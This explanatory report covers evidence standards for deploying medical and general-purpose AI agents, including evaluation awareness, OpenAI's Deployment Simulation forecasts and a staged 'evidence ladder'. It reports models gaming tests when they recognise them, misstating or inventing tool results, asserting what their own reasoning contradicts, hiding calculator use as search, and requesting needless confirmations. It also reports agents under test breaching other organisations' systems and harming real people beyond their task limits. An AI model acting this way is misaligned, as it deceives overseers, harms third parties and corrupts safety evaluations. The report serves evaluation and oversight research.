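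Drift is slow to show up in small samples. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month in phase 3, doctors review 5% of them, and the share of unsafe renewals rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. The software now makes about 20 unsafe renewals a month, but there is a 36% chance that the 50 reviewed cases include none of them. Finding one would be weak evidence of an increase, since doctors would have found at least one in 22% of months at the old rate. Reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs, and fewer of the rest, would make better use of the same doctors' time.

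### Advice that changes the outcome

Direct monitoring can also make a model look less accurate when its advice works. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent shock in 30 of the 40. The records then contain 10 cases of shock among 100 alerts, so the model's positive predictive value seems to have fallen from 40% to 10%, although the model has not changed.

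The records also don't show which of the model's warnings were wrong. Ninety flagged patients never went into shock, 30 because treatment saved them and 60 because the warning was a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that the warning signs are harmless, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective. Advice can also appear more accurate than it is. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the prediction counts as correct when the patient dies.

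One solution is to keep hiding the advice for a small random group of patients, so that staff can see how often the predicted event happens without it. This is easiest to justify while the benefit is uncertain. Once the advice is known to save lives, a hospital would have to use weaker methods, such as expert review of a sample of charts or a comparison of overall death rates before and after an update.

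### Deciding when to stop

Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. If the company misses an obligation, the office can demand more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. But the agreement sets no fixed point at which officials must use these powers, and stopping the service gets harder as more patients rely on it.

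A numerical rule would help. Suppose the state will tolerate one unsafe renewal in 1,000 and decides to pause the pilot if doctors find four among the 1,000 patients of phase 2. At the tolerated rate, the pilot would pause by mistake only about 2% of the time. If the true rate were five times as high, it would pause about 73% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe systems but interrupt more safe ones. Some events, such as a death plausibly caused by a renewal, should pause the system after a single case.

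### Updates

Every update raises the question of how much of the old evidence still applies. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their risks are. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the original assessment covered.

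A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on local records, provided the new version catches at least as many cases on fresh data without raising more alerts. If the new version fails this test, the hospital keeps the old one. The plan should require comparing each version with the one originally approved as well as with its predecessor, because small losses could otherwise add up. Plans of this kind work best for narrow changes. A manufacturer that replaces the language model behind a chatbot cannot list the changes in advance, because nearly any answer may change.

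Running the old and new versions on the same cases reduces the work of re-testing. If they give different advice in 3% of 5,000 cases, experts can concentrate on those 150. The experts should still check some of the other cases, because both versions can make the same mistake. If the new version changes what the system may do or how users interact with it, testing on old cases is not enough, and the system should go back to closer supervision.

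Doctronic may soon face this problem. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found 31% of its referrals overcautious. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would then approve about 807 instead of 720. About one in nine of those approvals would be for the kind of request it used to send to a doctor, and the tuning might also let through some requests that doctors had agreed needed review. The 91% agreement rate applies to the more cautious version, but the agreement doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after an update.

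## Why general-purpose agents strain each kind of evidence

Doctronic's software does one job for a fixed list of drugs. A general-purpose agent can do many kinds of tasks and use tools to act as well as advise, so the same system might explain a side effect and reschedule a clinic's appointments. It differs from a single-purpose advisor in four ways that matter for evidence. It has no fixed use, its actions have consequences of their own, developers replace it every few months, and it can often detect when it is being tested.

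### No fixed use

Retrospective and external validation depend on test cases that resemble future ones. A hospital knows roughly what its next 1,000 patients will be like, so a sepsis team can draw test cases from the last 1,000. The developer of a general agent doesn't know what people will ask it to do, and people give a more capable version tasks that nobody gave the old one.

A bigger test set does not solve this. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test cases without causing harm. By the rule of three, its harm rate on that mix of cases is probably below 0.03%. But if the test set covers 1,000 kinds of task, with ten cases each, a patient who uses the agent only to ask about insulin doses is relying on ten cases, and a clean record on ten cases is compatible with a harm rate as high as 26%.

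The mix of requests also changes while the software stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved in ordinary use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the weeks one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions, but a test set drawn from one month's requests can still be a poor guide to the next month's.

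### Actions through tools

Silent mode works for a sepsis alert because the hospital can log the score and hide it. Suppose a clinic instead asks an agent to sort out a double booking. The agent reads the calendar, messages one of the patients, waits for an answer and then moves an appointment. The clinic can't test all of these steps silently, because the patient can answer only if the message is actually sent, and blocking it ends the test at that step.

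The clinic could let software invent the patient's answer, but the silent trial would then become a simulation in which small errors accumulate. Williams and colleagues note that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one run. If each invented answer has a 99% chance of being close enough to the real one, a run with 100 of them has only a 37% chance of staying realistic throughout.

Checking each hidden action separately isn't enough either. In describing its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI says developers need to ask what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. For example, an agent may be allowed to cancel duplicate appointments, but if it cancels 40 in a row, it may have misread the calendar.

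### Versions that change faster than trials

The breast-screening trial MASAI took almost five years to report its main outcome. The four versions of GPT-5 that Williams and colleagues studied all reached users within about seven months, and GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1. A trial of GPT-5.1 with a two-week outcome, like the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, would have had to enrol all its patients within 15 days to finish follow-up before GPT-5.2 came out. The pace has not slowed much since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

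A developer can keep an old version running for the people in a trial so that updates don't affect the comparison, but the result then applies to software that most users no longer use.

Versions of a model can differ greatly, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates of 11 rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A trial's findings about people probably stay valid longer than its findings about a model. Users' habit of leaving out important symptoms, for example, does not disappear when a new version arrives.

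### Recognising a test

Unlike a sepsis model, which gives a patient the same score whether or not it is being tested, a language model may change its answer if the wording of a question reveals that it is a test. This evaluation awareness weakens simulation studies in particular, but it affects any test with invented cases.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

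The latest figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation.

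Developers' own figures are lower, partly because they count something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found a rate of 16% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo counted only cases in which the model put its awareness into words, so the fall could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises as many but mentions them less often.

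None of these percentages measures how much better or worse a model behaves when it recognises a test. As cheema complains, Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of that effect. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting, illegitimate shortcut, and took it in 34% of runs. When the instructions also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it took the shortcut in 7%. The same addition barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If the result for Fable 5.2 holds more widely, tests that the model recognises as tests will make it look more honest than it is.

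Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it does well in practice.

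Since the bias can go either way, testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They could use only the runs in which the agent showed no sign of suspicion, but few may be left. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without causing harm, which by the rule of three puts its harm rate below 0.3%. If it considered whether it was being tested in 960 of those runs, the remaining 40 only put the rate below about 7%. The agent may also have recognised the test in some of those 40 without showing it.

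### Deployment Simulation

Testers can avoid most of the clues by using conversations that really happened. In June 2026 Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, published a method of this kind called Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation at one of the user's messages and discard everything after it.
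3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of those already known.
5. Have another model, with fixed instructions, count the replies that show each kind. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
6. After release, count the same things in real conversations with the new model and compare.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the figure for real ones.

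The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier versions. For GPT-5.4, it covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

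| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Producing hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

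The forecast in the last row was too low by a factor of 21. In the last two rows, the forecasts were below the old model's rates, so a developer who trusted them would have expected an improvement, but the actual rates rose.

Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast was closer for 11 of them, but its average error was no smaller. It did better on large changes, with the closer forecast for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is of limited help because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

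Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Over three releases, the rate of a particular kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%).

Thirteen is a small number, and five cases account for the whole difference. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where every version had a failure rate of zero on the hard prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change. The simulation forecast failure rates of around one reply in 100,000 there, so its forecasts depended on very few replies. The result still counts against hard prompts, because a test that every version passes cannot show which version is safer.

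The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the method and registered a new set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, though ideally they would have come before the release. The team later corrected errors in two sets of comparison figures, which made the simulation look less impressive.

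Most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold one, seem to have come from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product, not from using old conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had matched the product's set-up perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they believe was the main mismatch.

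The search for new misbehaviour has had one success, and only in hindsight. It would have caught the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it. The trick was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find rare misbehaviour.

### Simulated tools

For agents, the simulation also has to supply the results of tool calls. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI staff. A language model simulated the tools. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time, and a database of past tool results, and it had read-only access to network services.

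A second model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

These results are promising for the hardest case, but repeating a model's own tasks is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour. The record of the original run becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from it. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 on coding work but does not report how they turned out. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section of forecasts based on internal Codex work.

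### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The researchers cut off about 100,000 of these conversations before the final reply and had five newer OpenAI models write it. The resulting forecasts were rough, with about 95% within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is still informative because the real rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies. In the main study, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

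The public data was least useful for agents. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The WildChat conversations come from a time when chatbots rarely used tools, and about two-thirds of them contain at most two user messages. An outside auditor could use WildChat to check how often a new chatbot produces hateful content, but would need a newer collection to check how an agent handles a clinic's calendar.

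### Between past cases and live ones

Deployment Simulation falls between retrospective validation and silent mode. It resembles retrospective validation because the cases are old and the new system cannot affect the people in them. It resembles silent mode because the cases are an ordinary sample of recent use, the replies stay hidden, and the aim is to learn how the system would behave if it went live now. But because it does not run on live data, it can miss faults in the real product's connections. The calculator forecast shows how much such differences between simulation and live use can matter.

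Its forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The main study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded Codex and the API that other companies use to build the model into their own products. The sample therefore doesn't include a parent's question about an uploaded photo of a rash, or conversations with a clinic's booking agent that runs on the model.

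The method tests one reply at a time. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those forecasts concerned chat. An agent can make a small mistake at step three that does damage at step 90. OpenAI says that a useful test should match real runs in length as well as content.

A forecast also covers only the replies. It might correctly predict that 200 replies in 100,000 will misstate a tool's result, but it cannot show how many users will notice, how many will act on the mistake or whether anyone will be harmed. It will usually miss very rare failures, too. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

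### Tests that cause harm

Testing a sepsis model on past, hidden or invented cases does not put patients at risk from its advice. Testing an agent can itself cause harm if its actions reach beyond the test environment.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It was one of several incidents across the sector. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing.

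Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching old transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Testers therefore cannot assume a test was harmless just because nobody reported a problem at the time.

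Evaluation awareness can make such incidents worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the AISI incident in a simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

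Real tools and internet access make a test more informative and harder for the agent to recognise as a test, but they also give the agent more ways to do damage. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning labels the situation as simulated, since the model may be wrong about that.

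## An evidence ladder for general-purpose agents

No single study can show that an agent is safe for everything people might ask it to do. Several groups have therefore proposed granting authority in steps, each requiring stronger evidence than the last. Most of these proposals come from medicine, but the same steps can apply to other work.

### Published proposals

The idea of copying drug trials goes back at least to Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. Jacqueline You and colleagues adapted it for hospitals in 2025. As Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe it, the scheme has four phases:

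1. Safety: the team runs the system on old records, or silently on live ones.
2. Efficacy: the system runs on live data under near-ideal conditions, with its output still hidden from most staff.
3. Effectiveness: several departments use the system, and the team compares the results with ordinary care.
4. Monitoring: the hospital watches for drift, harm and unequal results, and can withdraw the system.

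The scheme also covers software that is not a medical device. But an agent's developer may replace the model before the last phase begins.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes a trial of the whole system, including the model, its users, their screens and the process for updating it, all of which could change during the trial. Adaptive drug trials offer a precedent. The method needs a steady supply of outcome data, which is hard to collect. A good result would also be evidence about the whole process more than about any one version of the system. The paper warns that the risks may outweigh the benefits for fully autonomous systems, so the method is least suited to those systems, at the top of the ladder.

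*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and the hospital and limits what the agent may do. The agent can propose any step, but it can use only registered "skills", each with stated inputs, patients and limits. A skill goes through its own tests, then a silent run, then a live study in which clinicians make the final decisions, and then monitoring. Before a skill moves to the next stage, the hospital needs pass marks set in advance, named people in charge and a way to reverse the decision. Any change to a model, prompt or set of rules creates a new version.

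Xu and colleagues also point out that two skills can each pass their tests and still be unsafe together, for instance because they assume different patient groups. A chain of skills therefore needs its own test. Their example, nine skills for osteoporosis care, has been designed but not built.

Mukundan and colleagues organise the evidence by claim instead of by phase. In what they call a Validity Case, an institution states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the people and setting it covers, and who can suspend the system. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

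| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin | Get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

The last consequence matters especially for agents, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done.

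In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how much a generative system changes what people can do, both while using it and later without it. They propose that evaluators list the affected groups and their goals, choose measures, predict how the system might help or harm each group, and then follow the groups over time. A school experiment cited by Mukundan and colleagues shows why the follow-up matters. Students with access to GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice, but once they lost access they did worse than students who had never had it. Mondal and Bhardwaj also describe 28 cases from several fields in which benchmark results and usefulness diverged, though these cases don't establish how often this happens.

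*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ladder for agents outside medicine, in this case ones that map disasters from satellite images. An agent would pass benchmarks, replay past emergencies, run hidden during live ones, work under supervision and finally handle minor tasks alone. It would move down a level if it failed, and the emergency services would set the pass marks. The paper also shows why task completion is a poor pass mark. On one benchmark, a set-up using the older model GPT-4o scored 79.7% for task success but only 25.4% for the correctness of its tool calls.

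### The levels

The ladder below combines these proposals with evidence on how each kind of study fails. No published scheme has exactly this form, and nobody has tested whether systems that meet its requirements do less harm.

| Permission | Evidence needed first | Endpoint | Minimum number of cases | Who checks | What sends it back a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden output on live cases | Replay of past cases, with planted faults | Dangerous cases caught; needless alarms | 300 of the most dangerous kind, none missed | People who did not build the system | Any action that reaches the outside world |
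| Visible advice | Hidden run | Correct output in time, counting every failure | Enough to include 200 dangerous cases | Specialists who cannot see the output | Accuracy below a floor set in advance, or more harm with the advice than without |
| Action with approval | Randomized comparison with and without the advice | What happens to people or money | Depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting | Assessors who do not know which cases had advice | Approvers who miss too many planted errors |
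| Action alone, under a cap | Approved actions, with planted errors to test the approvers | Harm per action | 3*H* ÷ *B* if the record is clean, more if it is not | Auditors who can suspend the system | A set number of errors in a random sample, or one breach of the cap |

Here *B* is the benefit of each action and *H* is the loss from each harm, as in the simple release rule. The table gives few fixed numbers because the right number depends on the risk. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts a staged scheme for new surgical techniques to AI, also rejects fixed patient counts for each stage.

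The required evidence gets stronger as the agent gets closer to doing something irreversible. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends this principle for software that guides gallbladder surgery. Low-stakes tasks need fewer steps, so an agent that only sorts invoices into folders could skip the randomized trial. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a proposal for AI that judges people, would accept laboratory tests or past data for product recommendations but require a monitored field trial and then certification for decisions on welfare eligibility.

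Permission applies to one version of the agent, one class of task and one cap on damage, never to a model in general. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly proposes that an outside body certify the most autonomy a particular agent may have in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the setting. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraws it automatically if, for example, a model upgrade makes results worse. The cap on damage limits *H*, which reduces the number of cases needed.

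Moving up the ladder should be harder than moving down. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires both good results and a person's recorded consent before an agent gains authority, but lets the software withdraw it by itself. The paper's only experiment was a small test of output quality, so it provides little evidence about whether the promotion rules work.

### An agent that pays suppliers

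Suppose a manufacturer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. About 100 have a fault that should stop payment, such as a duplicate charge, a wrong amount or bank details changed by a fraudster. Clerks catch 80 of these and pay the other 20, at an average cost of $600 each after recoveries. The company wants a general-purpose agent to take over some of the work. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

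The finance team first tests the agent on past invoices, 2,000 sound and 600 faulty, and gives it only the information clerks had at the time. The team changed the bank details on 300 of the faulty invoices itself, because real fraud of this kind is rare. The agent handles each invoice five times, because an agent that catches a fault in only four runs out of five will let some faults through.

The agent catches all 300 changed accounts every time. By the rule of three, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such cases, although real fraudsters may be more skilful than the finance team. It also catches 279 of the other 300 faults and wrongly holds 60 sound invoices. In a normal month it would hold about 300 sound invoices and 93 faulty ones, so about one in four holds would be correct.

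Next, the agent reads live invoices for two months but can't pay anyone or send messages, and the clerks don't see its recommendations. It doesn't answer in time for 300 of the 20,000 invoices because their attachments arrive late, and these count as failures. Specialists examine every invoice on which the agent and the clerks disagree, without knowing who recommended what. Suppliers' monthly statements later reveal errors that both the agent and the clerks missed.

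The clerks paid 40 faulty invoices, or 20 a month. The agent would have held 32 of these, but it would also have paid 6 faulty invoices that the clerks held. If the clerks had followed all of the agent's good advice and none of its bad advice, they would have paid 8 faulty invoices, or 4 a month. If they had followed the bad advice too, they would have paid 14, or 7 a month.

To find out what clerks do with the advice, the company randomizes whether they see it on each invoice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials like this. The company hopes to cut faulty payments from 0.2% of invoices to 0.1%. By the standard formula, it needs about 23,500 invoices in each arm, or almost five months of work. Auditors who don't know which invoices came with advice find 21 faulty payments with it and 47 without it. Because the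 same clerks handle both sets of invoices, what they learn from the advice may carry over to invoices without it (contamination) and hide some of the benefit. The company also compares late payments to small suppliers between the two arms, since needless holds could hurt those suppliers even if the company saves money.

The agent now prepares payments for clerks to approve. The company hopes eventually to drop approval for invoices under $500 that match both an order and a delivery and come from a known supplier whose bank details have not changed. It receives 4,000 of these a month.

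Few corrections may mean that the agent is good or that the clerks have stopped looking. Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to find out. Over three months, auditors add 300 bad payments to this class, and the software removes them before any money moves. Clerks catch 240, or 80%. They also find 8 bad payments among the agent's own 12,000, so the true number is probably about 10. Allowing for chance, it could be as high as about 18, or 0.15% of the agent's payments.

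An unsupervised payment saves $2 of a clerk's time. A bad payment costs at most $600, which is the $500 limit plus $100 to fix the mistake. Even at the higher error rate, the expected loss is 0.0015 × $600 = $0.90 per payment, which is less than the $2 saved, so the agent qualifies.

The cap makes this possible. With a clean record, 900 payments (3 × $600 ÷ $2) would have been enough. For invoices of $200,000, the same formula gives about 300,000 clean payments, probably more than the company will ever make at that size.

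The agent then pays invoices without approval, but only in this class, up to $500 each and $50,000 a day in total. The bank enforces both limits, so the agent can't change them. Auditors check 200 random payments a month. If they find three bad payments in a quarter, the agent needs approval again. This would happen by chance in about 1% of quarters at the expected error rate, and in about 94% if the rate rose to one bad payment in 100. A single payment to a changed bank account also restores the approval requirement immediately.

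An agent's authority may also need to shrink even when the agent has not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If the market is severely disrupted, the evidence no longer applies, and the agent drops to lower limits, mandatory approval or advice only. A wave of invoice fraud could justify the same response here. Shajari also points out that the rules can change while an action waits in a queue, so the software has to recheck the agent's authority just before the money moves. So far, the only tests of the design have used a simulated broker.

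### When the model changes

Completing the whole ladder takes more than ten months, and developers may release several versions of the agent in that time. If the agent had to start over with every release, it would never finish.

The company can instead replay the past cases with the new version, as in Deployment Simulation, and run it hidden alongside the old one. If the two rarely disagree and specialists don't prefer the old version's answers, the new version can start at payment with approval. The randomized trial mostly measured how clerks use advice, so the company needs to repeat it only if the new version presents its advice differently or often disagrees with the old one.

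There is not yet enough evidence to let the new version make payments without clerks' approval. Another month of approved payments would be enough if clerks found no more than five bad ones among 4,000, assuming they still catch 80% of errors. Until then, the old version can keep paying without approval if the developer still offers it.

### Objections

Small companies can't do all this alone. A firm with 500 invoices a month would need nearly eight years to run the same randomized trial. Twenty such firms could finish it in five months by pooling their invoices, and *The Evidence Ladder* recommends shared test cases and templates for the same reason. Each firm would still need a short hidden run of its own, since Mukundan and colleagues say a provider's evidence can't replace a local justification. Mondal and Bhardwaj defend the cost of testing by arguing that the harm in their cases was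 far greater. But something went wrong in all of those cases, and developers of harmless products would have to pay for testing too.

Delay also costs money. During the randomized trial, the manufacturer makes about 26 faulty payments that advice would have prevented, which cost $15,600. Three months of approvals in the narrow class use another $24,000 of clerks' time. These sums are modest for a company that pays 120,000 invoices a year, but a similar delay in a hospital could lead to deaths.

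Competition makes the problem worse. If customers can't tell a tested agent from an untested one, a developer that waits loses sales to one that doesn't. *The Evidence Ladder* argues that staged releases keep public trust better than rushed ones, but gives no data. The ladder helps a little because a developer can already sell visible advice while it collects evidence for the higher levels. A more reliable solution is for regulators or large buyers to demand the same evidence from every seller.

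A harder objection is that many people already use general assistants for medical and financial advice without anyone's permission. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 British doctors in which 20% used generative AI in their practice. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which physicians examined 888 answers that four public chatbots gave to patients' questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The study didn't measure how often chatbots give unsafe answers in ordinary use, and newer models may do better.

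An evidence ladder can't stop someone from asking a chatbot about chest pain, and a ban on answering would hurt people who have no doctor to ask. The developer can still treat medical advice as a class of task once enough people use the product for it. It could measure errors in a sample of conversations, and it could randomize changes to the product and track what users did next. Actions are easier to control than advice because a pharmacy can refuse a prescription and a bank can refuse a payment, whatever the assistant recommends.

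Counting cases also can't rule out catastrophe. Showing that an agent causes a disaster less than once in 10 million uses would take 30 million uses without one, and by then the agent would already be in wide use.

The cap on damage helps only if it covers every copy of the model. The manufacturer can lose at most $50,000 a day through its agent, but if 10,000 companies use the same model with the same cap, one fault in the model could cost them $500 million in total in a day. The model's developer would need its own limits, such as releasing an update to a few companies first and being able to stop all copies at once.

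Some harms, such as help with a biological weapon or an agent escaping its operators' control, have no such cap. For these, a developer needs evidence that the model lacks the ability, or that its safeguards hold against skilled attackers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a stated setting. A safety case can use test results, but it must also include an argument for why the untested situations are safe. Without that argument, a good record with invoices does not justify releasing the model.

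### Rules that could carry a ladder

Some medical regulation already has parts of a ladder. Utah's prescription pilot has phases, and the FDA's grid ranks products by risk. But Abulibdeh and colleagues note that current rules for medical devices do not require registered trials showing better patient outcomes.

The EU's AI Act applies more widely, with duties for high-risk systems that also cover uses such as hiring, but it doesn't specify a study design or number of cases for them. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying suppliers. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but it doesn't require evidence that the tools choose better workers. Two other documents make voluntary recommendations. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that developers demonstrate validity before deployment, and *The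 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, capabilities and setting.

A June 2026 U.S. executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. That is enough time to replay past cases and attack the safeguards, but not to complete the manufacturer's two-month hidden run or its randomized trial.

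Several states require large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has required them since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Both also require reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could use its framework to state what evidence each level of authority requires, and an auditor could check whether the developer met those requirements.

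None of the three laws requires a developer to do this or to run a randomized trial before an agent acts alone. California's law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent could make bad payments for years without coming near that threshold.

A contract is probably the quickest route for supplier payments. The manufacturer can require notice of every new version and access to the old one while it tests the replacement, and its bank can enforce the limits. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives companies a checklist for this preparation, including which decisions need human review beforehand, afterwards or not at all.
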